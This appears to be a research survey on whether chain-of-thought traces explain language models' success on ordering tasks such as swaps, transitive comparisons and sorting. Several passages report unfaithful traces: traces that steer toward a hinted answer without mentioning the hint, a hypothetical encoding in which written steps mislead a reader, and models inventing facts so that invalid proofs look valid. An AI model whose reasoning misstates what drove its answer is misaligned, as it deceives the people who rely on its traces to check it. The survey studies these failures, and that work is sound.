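# Does chain-of-thought prompting explain rule following by language models on ordering tasks?

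## Ordering tasks, written reasoning and what following a rule means

A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write such text by showing it worked examples or by telling it to think step by step. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the practice in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that it raised the accuracy of large models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems.

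Researchers often study chain-of-thought prompting on ordering tasks, whose answers depend on the order of items or on applying operations in sequence. These tasks have short, exact rules, and a good trace (the chain of thought that a model writes for one problem) looks like somebody applying the rule line by line. This resemblance naturally suggests that the model got the answer right because it followed the rule. This explanation may be correct, but it combines several claims, and separating them requires some knowledge of the tasks, of how models produce text, and of what following a rule means.

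### Three kinds of ordering task

In a transitive comparison problem, the solver receives facts about some pairs and must compare a pair that those facts don't mention. For example, if Ann is taller than Bea, Cy is taller than Dee, and Bea is taller than Cy, is Ann taller than Dee? Psychologists call the required step transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B above C. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such problems with questions such as whether windmills are larger than toasters, which most people can answer from general knowledge without a chain of premises.

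A direct answer, with no written steps, is just "Yes". A trace might read:

> Ann is taller than Bea. Bea is taller than Cy, so Ann is taller than Cy. Cy is taller than Dee, so Ann is taller than Dee. Yes.

The trace lists the facts in a usable order and includes a statement that is not in the problem, that Ann is taller than Cy. The last step depends on that statement.

Swap problems ask where an object ends up. Suppose Ann holds a ball, Bea a book and Cy a cup. Ann and Bea swap, then Bea and Cy swap, then Ann and Bea swap again. What does Ann hold? The direct answer is "The cup". A trace would normally write out the whole arrangement after every swap:

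| | Ann | Bea | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ball | book | cup |
| Ann and Bea swap | book | ball | cup |
| Bea and Cy swap | book | cup | ball |
| Ann and Bea swap | cup | book | ball |

Keeping a record like this up to date is called state tracking, and working out the final arrangement after a series of rearrangements is called permutation composition. A solver who works forwards and tracks only what Ann holds will fail, because the cup reaches her through Bea. A solver can also work backwards from Ann, who ends with what Bea held before the last swap. Bea got that from Cy, who started with the cup. Both methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the solver used. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the usual benchmark version, which has N people with N different objects and N pairwise swaps.

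Sorting is the most familiar ordering task. One test item in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) is to put "oven, costume, counterpart" in alphabetical order. "Oven" goes last because "o" comes after "c", and "costume" goes before "counterpart" because their third letters are "s" and "u".

Small problems like these no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) noted in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that leading models already scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, the older test collection that includes short swap and sorting problems. Their replacements are longer and stranger. In one, seven dancers trade partners many times, and some trades get a label, such as "Action 1", so that later steps can repeat them by label alone. In another, the model must sort words using an alphabet in which r and p have swapped places.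 The swap matters for the question of rule following because a model that has only learned the usual order of common words will get some of the list wrong.

### How a model produces text

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The network runs the input through a fixed number of layers and produces one token. One such run is a forward pass. The program then appends the new token to the input and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

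S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

where S<sub>0</sub> is the user's input, M is one forward pass, and ⊕ means "append".

If the answer is a single token, a model answering directly has one pass after the question to produce it. Russin and colleagues measured direct answers this way, running each model once and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". The model has to join all the premises it needs within the layers of that pass. Linking the tallest person to the shortest takes two joins in a row of four people and thirty-eight in a row of forty, but the number of layers is the same. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) identified early on that a likely reason models did badly at multi-step calculation was that a network with fixed depth cannot spend more computation on a harder problem before it answers.

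A trace loosens the limit. Once the words "Ann is taller than Cy" are part of the input, later passes can read them and need only make one more join. Levy and colleagues compare the situation to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and who may add one word to the board in each interval. The words on the board are then the only thing that carries progress forward. (In practice, programs store internal results from earlier passes to save time, but the store holds nothing that the network could not recompute from the tokens.)

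Even if the person couldn't solve the problem without the board, what they write on it may be a poor account of how they solved it. They may do several calculations in their head and write down only the last result, or use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

### Prompted, trained and default traces

Models come to write traces in different ways, and the differences affect what a trace can tell us.

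Prompting does not change the model. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before most of their arithmetic questions, and the model imitated the examples' format. Russin and colleagues tested twelve instruction-tuned models (trained to respond helpfully to requests) and added only "Let's think step by step" to the question.

Other researchers train a model on traces that they supply. Nye and colleagues called the space for such steps a scratchpad. For the sum 29 + 57, they trained the model on text that shows 9 plus 7, then the 6 and the carried 1, and then 2 plus 5 plus 1. Russin and colleagues similarly trained small four-layer transformers from scratch to write out the steps of a fixed reasoning algorithm. With this method, the experimenters know which procedure the text describes because they chose it, but this doesn't establish whether the network carries out that procedure when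 it writes the text.

A reasoning model writes a long trace by default, usually because it was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training for a model called R1-Zero. The model produced sixteen outputs for each question. An output earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and training favored outputs that scored above their group's average. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was correct or readable, and R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. This suggests that some of the readability of R1's traces comes from the added training and was not needed for getting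 answers right.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answer a model would give before its trace with the answer it gave afterwards, and found that how often the answer changed depended on the kind of model. It changed in 65% of cases for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the traces of a stronger reasoning model, but in only 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. The questions tested commonsense, science and legal-style analysis, so the figures for swap problems could be quite different. But the differences between models are large enough that a result about one kind is weak evidence about another.

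### Conforming to a rule and following it

Conforming to a rule means producing the outputs it prescribes, by whatever process, while following it means producing those outputs because the process applies the rule. In *Epistemic Rules* (2008), the philosopher Paul Boghossian illustrates the difference with a rule to answer every email as soon as it arrives. Someone who happens to answer a message at once has conformed to the rule, but they have followed it only if they answered at once because they had accepted the rule.

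On this view, conforming to a rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for following it. It is not sufficient because any stretch of behavior fits infinitely many rules. A model that solves every problem with up to seven swaps conforms to "carry out each swap", but also to "carry out the first seven swaps, then ignore the rest". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition, which relies on the same point. Conforming is not necessary because someone can follow a rule and still make a mistake. A model might misread the fourth swap and carry out all the others correctly. Its answer would probably be wrong, but it would be odd to say that it was not applying the rule.

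*Rules, Meaning and Intention* (Boghossian, 2005) argues that following a rule cannot always require an intention to follow it, although the philosopher Philip Pettit includes intention in his definition. To act on the intention to answer each email at once, a person has to reason: if this is a new email, I answer it; this is a new email; so I answer it. This reasoning itself uses a rule of logic. If using that rule also required an intention, acting on that intention would require more reasoning, and so on without end. The argument counts against the objection that a language model cannot follow rules in any interesting sense because rule following requires intention.

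We can probably leave intentions aside for language models. Boghossian allows a weaker notion of rule following that covers even a pocket calculator, which has no reasons for its answers. In this sense, the calculator adds if its "internalization" of the rule for addition explains why it gives the answers it does. By the same standard, a model follows the rule of transitive inference if something in its workings implements the rule and this explains its answers. Boghossian deliberately leaves open what internalizing a rule consists in. That question is much harder to settle for a network that learned from text than for a calculator, because an engineer can point to the calculator's circuit, but nobody designed the network's.

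### Four things that "explains" can mean

Someone who says that chain of thought explains a model's success on ordering tasks may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means for the height problem | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing steps raises accuracy | The model solves more such problems with a trace than without | Accuracy is the same or lower with traces |
| The steps cause the answer | The answer depends on what the trace says, for instance that Bea is taller than Cy | The answer stays the same when someone alters the steps |
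| The steps report what produced the answer | The model really went from Ann to Bea to Cy to Dee | Something that the trace leaves out settled the answer |
| The model applies a general rule at each step | The same rule yields each "so", whoever the people are | The steps go wrong in a regular way when names or lengths change |

The second claim concerns causal dependence, the degree to which changing a written step changes the answer. The third concerns faithfulness, or whether the trace is a true account of what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, treat faithfulness as the more demanding of the two. They hold that a faithful trace must contain steps that affect the conclusion and must also be complete, meaning that it includes every factor critical to the result. They also list soundness, or correct reasoning, but do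 not strictly require it, since a trace can accurately describe bad reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. In some distilled models, the trace then led the model towards X and raised its confidence in that answer, without ever mentioning the hint's influence. In reasoning models, they found traces that did mention the hint, although the model had been confident of X from the start and the trace hardly changed that. They count this second kind of trace as more faithful. Under the stricter definition, it would be unfaithful because the answer did not depend on it. Some of the disagreement about whether traces are faithful comes from this difference in definitions.

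In the height problem, the first claim could be true and the other three false. Suppose that a model solves 60 out of 100 such problems directly and 90 with a trace (the numbers are invented). The first claim is then true. But Ann appears only as the taller person in a pair, and Dee only as the shorter. When the facts form a single chain, that is enough to identify the tallest and the shortest person. A model could therefore answer "yes" by checking which side each name falls on, without joining any facts. Suppose the model does this, that the check often needs more than one pass, and that the trace's tokens help only by providing more passes. Then changing the words of the trace would not change the answer, the trace describes a chain of inferences that did not produce the answer, and the model never applied the rule of transitive inference.

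Extra tokens can improve the accuracy of some recent models even when the tokens are meaningless. Wei and colleagues found no such effect in 2022. When they had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, and they concluded that the extra computation was not what helped. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed meaningless filler, such as dots or counting, between the question and the answer. The accuracy of the model DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations where each value depends on an earlier one. A gain in accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that the content of the steps mattered. However, the comparison was between filler and nothing, so it does not show that the content of real steps has no effect.

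A better choice of questions can rule out the shortcut. If we add a fifth person, Eve, who is shorter than Dee, we can ask whether Bea is taller than Dee. Bea and Dee each appear once as the taller and once as the shorter, so checking sides doesn't help. Russin and colleagues took a similar precaution. They gave their small transformers orderings of nine items and asked no questions involving the item at either end.

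Other combinations are possible. Levy and colleagues describe a process that computes a sequence of numbers, each from all the ones before it, but adds ten to every number when writing it down and subtracts ten when reading it back. The process needs the written numbers to reach its result, but they would mislead a reader who took them literally. A model might also write "Ann is never the shorter one, so she is the tallest", and answer "yes" for that reason. The trace would then cause the answer and truthfully report the reason for it, even though the model used no transitive inference. A model that reliably joins the facts within a single pass would follow the rule but gain nothing from writing steps.

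## Where written steps raise accuracy on ordering tasks and where they lower it

The first of the four claims, that writing steps raises accuracy, is the easiest to test. Researchers have a model solve the same problems with and without written steps and compare the scores. Written steps have often raised accuracy a great deal on short ordering tasks with an exact rule, but on some other ordering tasks they have made no difference or lowered it.

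### Early results

Wei and colleagues tried two simple tasks in 2022. In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model says whether it is still heads up. The largest version of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did far better when the examples in its prompt included written steps:

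| Task | Direct answer | Steps before the answer | Steps after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters of two words | 5.8% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Coin with two people | 49.0% | 99.6% | 50.2% |

Guessing gets about 50% on the coin task. The last column shows a control whose examples gave the answer before the reasoning. This control did not raise accuracy, though it should have if the reasoning helped only by activating knowledge from the model's training.

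Written steps helped large models much more than small ones. On last letters, PaLM 540B, the largest model Wei and colleagues tested, reached about 99% with steps and 7.6% without. The version of LaMDA with 8 billion parameters rose only from 1.5% to about 11%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the method generally helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. PaLM 540B could already solve the coin problems without written steps.

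The examples in the prompts all had two words. On longer names, direct answers failed, while PaLM 540B with written steps got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. This drop is much larger than a constant error rate per word would produce, since 99% accuracy on two words would imply about 98% on four. Either the unfamiliar length itself caused the extra errors, or the model had learned something narrower from the examples than "do this for every word".

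These results are weaker evidence about rule following than they might seem. Wei and colleagues call the tasks "toy tasks" because the examples already contain a perfect solution and the model only has to repeat its steps with new symbols. In the coin problem, the order in which people take their turns does not affect the answer, and the sample trace only counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd. Accuracy also depended on how the steps were worded. When three people each wrote steps for the same coin examples, LaMDA's accuracy was 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write steps that worked, and a third wrote some that solved the task perfectly.

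Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues published BIG-Bench Hard, the collection that includes the short swap problems. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, they chose 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. With chain-of-thought examples, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of them. The collection also covers language understanding and commonsense, so we cannot tell from this count how much the ordering tasks gained.

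Besides swaps, the collection has a "logical deduction" task with three, five or seven objects. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* reproduces a three-object item about a black, an orange and a blue book on a shelf. The blue book is to the right of the orange one, the orange book is to the right of the black one, and the model must pick the leftmost. A random choice is right a third of the time. The model could also use a shortcut like the one in the height problem and pick the black book because it is the only one that no sentence places to the right of another. Kazemi and colleagues later designed their harder replacement so that guessing would score much lower, and removed as many shortcuts as they could.

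### Why ordering tasks usually gain

The broadest comparison, *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories combined, accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

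They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same division. Written steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but little or not at all on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

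Most ordering tasks fall on the side of this division where chain of thought helps. Sprague and colleagues count a task as symbolic if a program could solve it by manipulating symbols, and their examples include coin flips and word sorting. They also separated planning, which turns a question into formal expressions, from execution, which works those expressions out, and found that chain of thought helped mainly with execution. A swap problem needs hardly any planning because each sentence already states one operation. The rest is execution, a series of small steps that each produce a short, definite result the next step needs, so writing the steps out should help.

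Models did even better when they wrote only the plan and a symbolic solver, an ordinary program, carried it out, so the gain from writing steps doesn't show that it is the best way to execute a rule. Sprague and colleagues also point out that writing steps uses more computation than answering directly, and that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts. Their figures don't correct for this difference.

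Some ordering questions, such as which step comes next in a recipe, have no exact rule behind them. In *STEPS*, Wang, Wang and Yan (2023) gave models the start of a recipe and two candidates for the next step. The best model they tested, OPT-30B, chose correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not test chain-of-thought prompting, but suggested that it might help.

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on recipe ordering in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Goal-Oriented Tasks?*, with mixed results. They showed GPT-4 a recipe and a shuffled copy. When the model had to label each transition in the copy as correct, mistaken or a harmless variation, telling it to think step by step raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.5%. When it had to find the one transition that ruins the dish, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 54.2%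 for copies with half the steps moved, and from 72.9% to 57.1% for copies with a third moved. In one trace, GPT-4 wrote that sugar should go in before pasta so that it dissolves. That may be good cooking advice, but the task was to compare the copy with the original recipe, which adds the pasta first. A single trace can't establish that this was the usual cause of error, but written reasoning could plausibly do harm this way, by giving general knowledge more chances to displace the order in the question.

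### Switching reasoning on and off

The models in these studies are now old. Many newer ones have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison because the same network is tested both ways.

In one such test, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models from the Qwen and Gemma families to find the record at a given position in a long input, or to count the records of one category. Finding the twentieth record means keeping a running count, which is a very simple form of state tracking. Every gain was more than 30 points, and the largest was about 85:

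| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the record at a given position | Qwen | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| Find the record at a given position | Gemma | 26.3% | 78.0% |
| Count records of a category | Qwen | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count records of a category | Gemma | 30.3% | 61.7% |

Even with reasoning on, Gemma's accuracy generally fell for later positions and larger counts. The modes with reasoning on and off differed in their instructions and in how much text they allowed, so the gain can't be attributed to the written steps alone.

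*SyntaxBench* (2026) made the same comparison on tasks that involve the individual characters of a text. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with reasoning on and off on four tasks where it was already close to perfect, so a trace had little room to improve its score. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt included one worked example. *SyntaxBench* suggests that traces make the format of the final answer vary more, which lowers scores on tasks that the model can already do. If that is right, Qwen's lower score with reasoning on is weak evidence about whether it could apply the rule.

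The most serious problem with all these comparisons is that a model asked for a direct answer may reason in writing anyway, and many do. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They also told 29 open-weight models to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. The alternative is to force the model to answer before it can write anything else.

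The measured gain from chain of thought can depend heavily on whether the direct answers used for comparison were requested or forced. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 points over requested direct answers and 16.0 points over forced ones, so its requested answers were 13.3 points more accurate than its forced answers. Using forced answers also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. A small gain may therefore mean that the model did not need the steps, or that it wrote them in both conditions. Sprague and colleagues guarded against the second possibility by tracking where in the output the answer appeared. The problem is harder to avoid with the leading models of late 2026 because their makers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

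### Sorting long lists

A sorted list can be wrong in several ways, and a single accuracy figure hides which one occurred. The benchmark that Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, designed separates them. Its lists have between 2 and 256 items, and the items include ordinary integers, tiny decimals, English words, random strings and number words. The score for order is

order score = 1 − (UP + UN) / 2

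where UP is the share of all pairs in the output that are in the wrong order, and UN is the share of neighboring items that are. Suppose the model should return 1, 2, 3, 4 and returns 2, 1, 3, 4. One of the six pairs is wrong, and so is one of the three neighboring pairs, so the order score is 0.75.

A second score checks whether the model kept the items:

item score = 1 − (I<sup>+</sup> + I<sup>−</sup>) / 2

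Here I<sup>+</sup> and I<sup>−</sup> are the numbers of added and missing items, as shares of the original length. A model that returns 1, 2, 3 omits a quarter of the list and scores 0.875, although its order is perfect. Herbold calls this score "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the input, which is unrelated to whether a trace is faithful. A third score, for format, is 1 if the output is a valid Python list and lower otherwise. The total is the format score times the average of the other two, and longer lists count for more.

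In early 2025, the results for five of the seven models were:

| Model | Trained to reason | Total | Order | Items | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.819 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.704 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Yes | 0.524 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

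Reasoning models had both the best and the worst results. OpenAI's o3-mini did best and almost solved the benchmark, although its lead over GPT-4o was statistically significant only for lists of 256 items. The DeepSeek model, a much smaller version of the full R1, did worst. It fell furthest behind on format, while its order score was not far below Llama's. When it did output a list, the list was usually in good order.

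Herbold read many of the failed DeepSeek traces and found recurring patterns. In some, the model compared words letter by letter for so long that it ended with a general description of how sorting works. In others, it looked for an equation that would generate the numbers, or copied the whole list repeatedly and could lose items each time. Traces were longest, on average, for outputs that he could not read as a list. This fits his view that the model was "overthinking", though difficult lists might cause both long traces and bad answers.

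When asked to sort number words such as "one", "two" and "three" alphabetically, which gives "one, three, two", o3-mini often converted them to integers and returned those in numerical order. Such an answer scores high for order but loses its points for the items. The model applied numerical ordering correctly, although the task called for alphabetical ordering. Herbold reports that the models without trained reasoning did not have this problem. He also ran one list of each type through ChatGPT's web version of o3-mini, and tried number words twice. The model kept to alphabetical order in one run and converted the words in the other, so the same prompt could lead to either rule.

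On the harder tasks, DeepSeek-R1's order score rose for longer lists, but this improvement was misleading. Its item score dropped sharply at the same time because the model was returning sorted lists whose items didn't match those in the input.

### Broad problems and deep problems

SortBench compares models from different makers, which differ in much more than their traces. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) controlled the training in *Boule or Baguette?*. They built PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "if"), and trained models to judge whether each was true or false. Some models learned to give the verdict directly and others to write a proof first. To measure length generalization, they included only proofs up to the median length in training and used longer ones in the test.

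The problems came in four families that differed in depth (the number of steps a proof takes) and breadth (the number of different statements of a given size). The deepest family was based on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two pigeons. Proofs of such statements can become exponentially long.

| Family | Shape | Direct verdict | Proof first |
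|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| "If" statements only | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Is this item in the list? | Narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Pigeonhole statements | Narrow, deep | 83.4% | 36.6% |

These are averages for versions of the model Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, except on the pigeonhole family, where the models had 7 billion parameters and the direct models led by as much as 50 points. The result is surprising because one would expect written steps to help most on deep problems.

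Much of the proof-writing models' failure on the pigeonhole problems came from not finishing. Tong and colleagues counted the 49.4% of outputs that never reached a verdict as wrong. The models also did worse when they finished, recognizing 57.9% of the false statements for which they gave a verdict, compared with 80.9% for the direct models. The raw scores need some caution because 86.8% of the longer pigeonhole statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have beaten both groups. However, the direct models also got every true statement right, so they were not always answering "false".

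Tong and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to test whether the steps in some of the written proofs were valid. In the family of problems with only "if" statements, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 59 of 100 problems. Lean accepted every step of the proof for only 39% of those right verdicts, even though the proof format had raised accuracy more in this family than in any other.

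Tong and colleagues designed a companion task based on transitive inference to test whether the reversal was specific to logic. Its symbols form separate branches, such as branch A, where A1 leads to A2 and A2 leads to A3. The network receives two symbols and must determine whether the first leads to the second. Branch length represents depth, and the number of branches represents breadth. Training uses pairs that are close together, and the test uses pairs that are further apart. One small single-layer transformer answers directly. Another first reads a trace that lists every other symbol in the second symbol's branch.

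The direct network's accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to one over the square of the number of branches, while the network with traces stayed accurate. But the direct network did better as branches got longer. Doubling the network's width let the direct version learn branches twice as long, while the version with traces could learn branches only about 1.4 times as long. According to the analysis by Tong and colleagues, longer traces make it harder to pick out the one symbol that matters.

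Their explanation for the success of traces matters for rule following because it implies that the network can answer every question in the test by detecting a repeated symbol, however far apart the pair is. The network receives no information about token positions, so apart from the last token, only which symbols appear, and how often, affects its answer. If the question is whether A3 leads to A7, the input contains A3, A7 and the rest of branch A, so A3 appears twice. If the question is about A3 and B7, A3 appears once.

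A3 does not lead to A1, because the chain runs the other way. But the input for this question again contains all of branch A, with A3 twice, as it did for A3 and A7, so the network has to give both questions the same answer. The main experiment did not reveal this because its false examples always paired symbols from different branches. Tong and colleagues left reversed pairs mostly to future work, and accuracy tended to be lower in a side experiment that included them. So in this task, a trace produced excellent generalization to longer distances in a network that could not distinguish which of two symbols came first.

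### Unknown rules and scattered premises

In the tasks so far, the model knew the rule or had seen worked examples of it. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could discover a rule themselves. They wrote records of games that followed some normal rules and some invented ones. In the chess games, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In the poker games, five consecutive prime numbers might form a special hand. The model read a short record and had to state the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the actual rule.

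Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right. On one invented chess rule, models without trained reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored less than 25%. The other games showed a gap too. However, Jin and colleagues compared four reasoning models with four different models, and two of the reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, so some of the gap may come from size or training rather than from the reasoning traces.

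They also proposed a mathematical account of how longer reasoning can hurt. It treats the model's current belief as a point that each step moves towards or away from the correct answer. If e<sub>k</sub> is the error after step k, then

e<sub>k</sub> = (1 − γ<sub>k</sub>α<sub>k</sub>) e<sub>k−1</sub> − γ<sub>k</sub>ε<sub>k</sub>

where α<sub>k</sub> measures how relevant the step's question is, ε<sub>k</sub> is random error in answering it, and γ<sub>k</sub> is how far the step shifts the belief. A relevant question shrinks the old error, a misleading one (with negative α<sub>k</sub>) enlarges it, and every step adds some noise. Jin and colleagues conclude that there is a best length, after which more steps make things worse. This picture suits the gradual search for an unknown rule. It suits a swap problem less well, because an arrangement with two objects in the wrong places is simply wrong,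 and later swaps will not move it closer to the truth.

Even with known rules, a model has to find the one it needs next. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models facts and "if–then" rules made of nonsense words and asked for a written proof. They presented the same rules in different orders, which makes no logical difference. They measured each order on a scale from 1, where the rules appear in the order that the proof uses them, to −1, where they appear in reverse. An answer counted only if the whole proof was valid. With twelve rules, the success rates were:

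| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the proof) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All of these models wrote out their steps, so the study does not measure what the steps added. It does show that the order of the text still affected models that wrote out their steps. A system that always looked for a rule whose conditions were met, and then applied it, would have succeeded equally often in every row. The errors suggest that the models instead tended to take the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented a fact that made it apply, and the result still looked like a proof. These models are from 2023 and 2024,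 and stronger ones may be much less sensitive to order. GPT-4-turbo already lost less accuracy than the weaker models, at least relative to where it started.

### What a difference in accuracy leaves open

Making a problem longer does not necessarily rule out shortcuts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ordering test with 4 to 1,024 names. The model gets shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and must compare the two people at the ends of the line. With 1,024 names, the full chain has 1,023 links, but the shortcut from the height problem still works because the question is about the two ends. The test's designers acknowledge this and conclude that success does not require reconstructing the chain. They also caution that failure might come from trouble finding a statement in a long text rather than with inference.

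Asking about people in the middle of the line removes the shortcut, but the score still depends on the mix of near and distant pairs. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that small transformers were more confident about items further apart in rank, the opposite of what step-by-step chaining predicts. Two tests of the same rule could therefore show different gains from written steps just because they use different pairs.

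Averages can also hide effects. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 swap problems directly and 80 with a trace (again, the numbers are invented). The trace may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected ten answers and made ten others wrong. Researchers have to compare the answers problem by problem to tell which happened.

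## What a model computes in one pass and what writing down the state adds

A network's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence in one pass. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that problems require, makes this limit exact. The limit applies to only some ordering tasks, and experiments on trained networks suggest that it is only part of why written steps help.

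### The depth limit

Theorists study the limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Each gate in these circuits can check whether at least a given number of its inputs are on. The class NC<sup>1</sup> allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC<sup>1</sup> includes all of TC<sup>0</sup>, and most theorists think it also includes harder problems, though nobody has proved it.

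Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, summarizes how these classes apply to language models. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming logarithmic precision (the number of bits used for each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length). In the 1980s, David Barrington had shown that composing permutations of five objects is NC<sup>1</sup>-complete, so every problem in NC<sup>1</sup> translates easily into one about rearranging five objects. A TC<sup>0</sup> solution to the five-object problem would make the two classes equal. If the classes differ, no such transformer can give the final arrangement in one pass for sequences of every length.

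Written steps remove this obstacle, and the five-object problem can be solved with a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. In Lee's measurements, Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps. On problems with 100, 300 and 1,000 room swaps among five people, it used a median of 3,092, 9,037 and 27,661 reasoning tokens, or about 30 per swap. GPT-6.1 Sol's use fell from about 24 tokens per swap to 16 as the problems got longer, so it may have handled several swaps between written states.

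The theorem is about a single model given problems of unlimited length, so it does not rule out a direct answer to any particular problem. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, and a network could store a table of all 14,400 ways to compose two of them. For any maximum length, some fixed depth is enough. The theorem therefore can't explain why a model fails on a short swap problem, and Lee gives the same caution about errors on finite inputs.

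### Which ordering tasks run into the limit

Sorting numbers does not require more sequential steps as the list grows. To sort 31, 8 and 19, we can count how many of the numbers are smaller than each one. The counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are also the positions (starting from zero) in the sorted list. No count depends on another, so a circuit can compute them all at once, and a longer list needs more gates but no more depth. The answer format also helps somewhat when a model sorts without writing out intermediate steps. The model writes the sorted list one item at a time, so each item gets at least one pass, and the items already written show how much of the list is done.

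Comparing two people from a shuffled list of neighbor relations is harder. Suppose each fact gives the next person down in a height order, and the question is whether Bea is taller than Dee. If the facts came in height order, we could answer by comparing where the two names appear in the text. If they come in random order, the natural method is to start at Bea, find the fact about the person just below her, move to that person, and continue until we reach Dee or the end of the order. This takes very little memory, since we only have to remember one name at a time. Kousha Etessami proved in 1997 that the problem is complete for logarithmic space, the class of problems solvable with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. That class includes all of NC<sup>1</sup>, so if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, shuffled comparison also cannot be solved by constant-depth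 threshold circuits.

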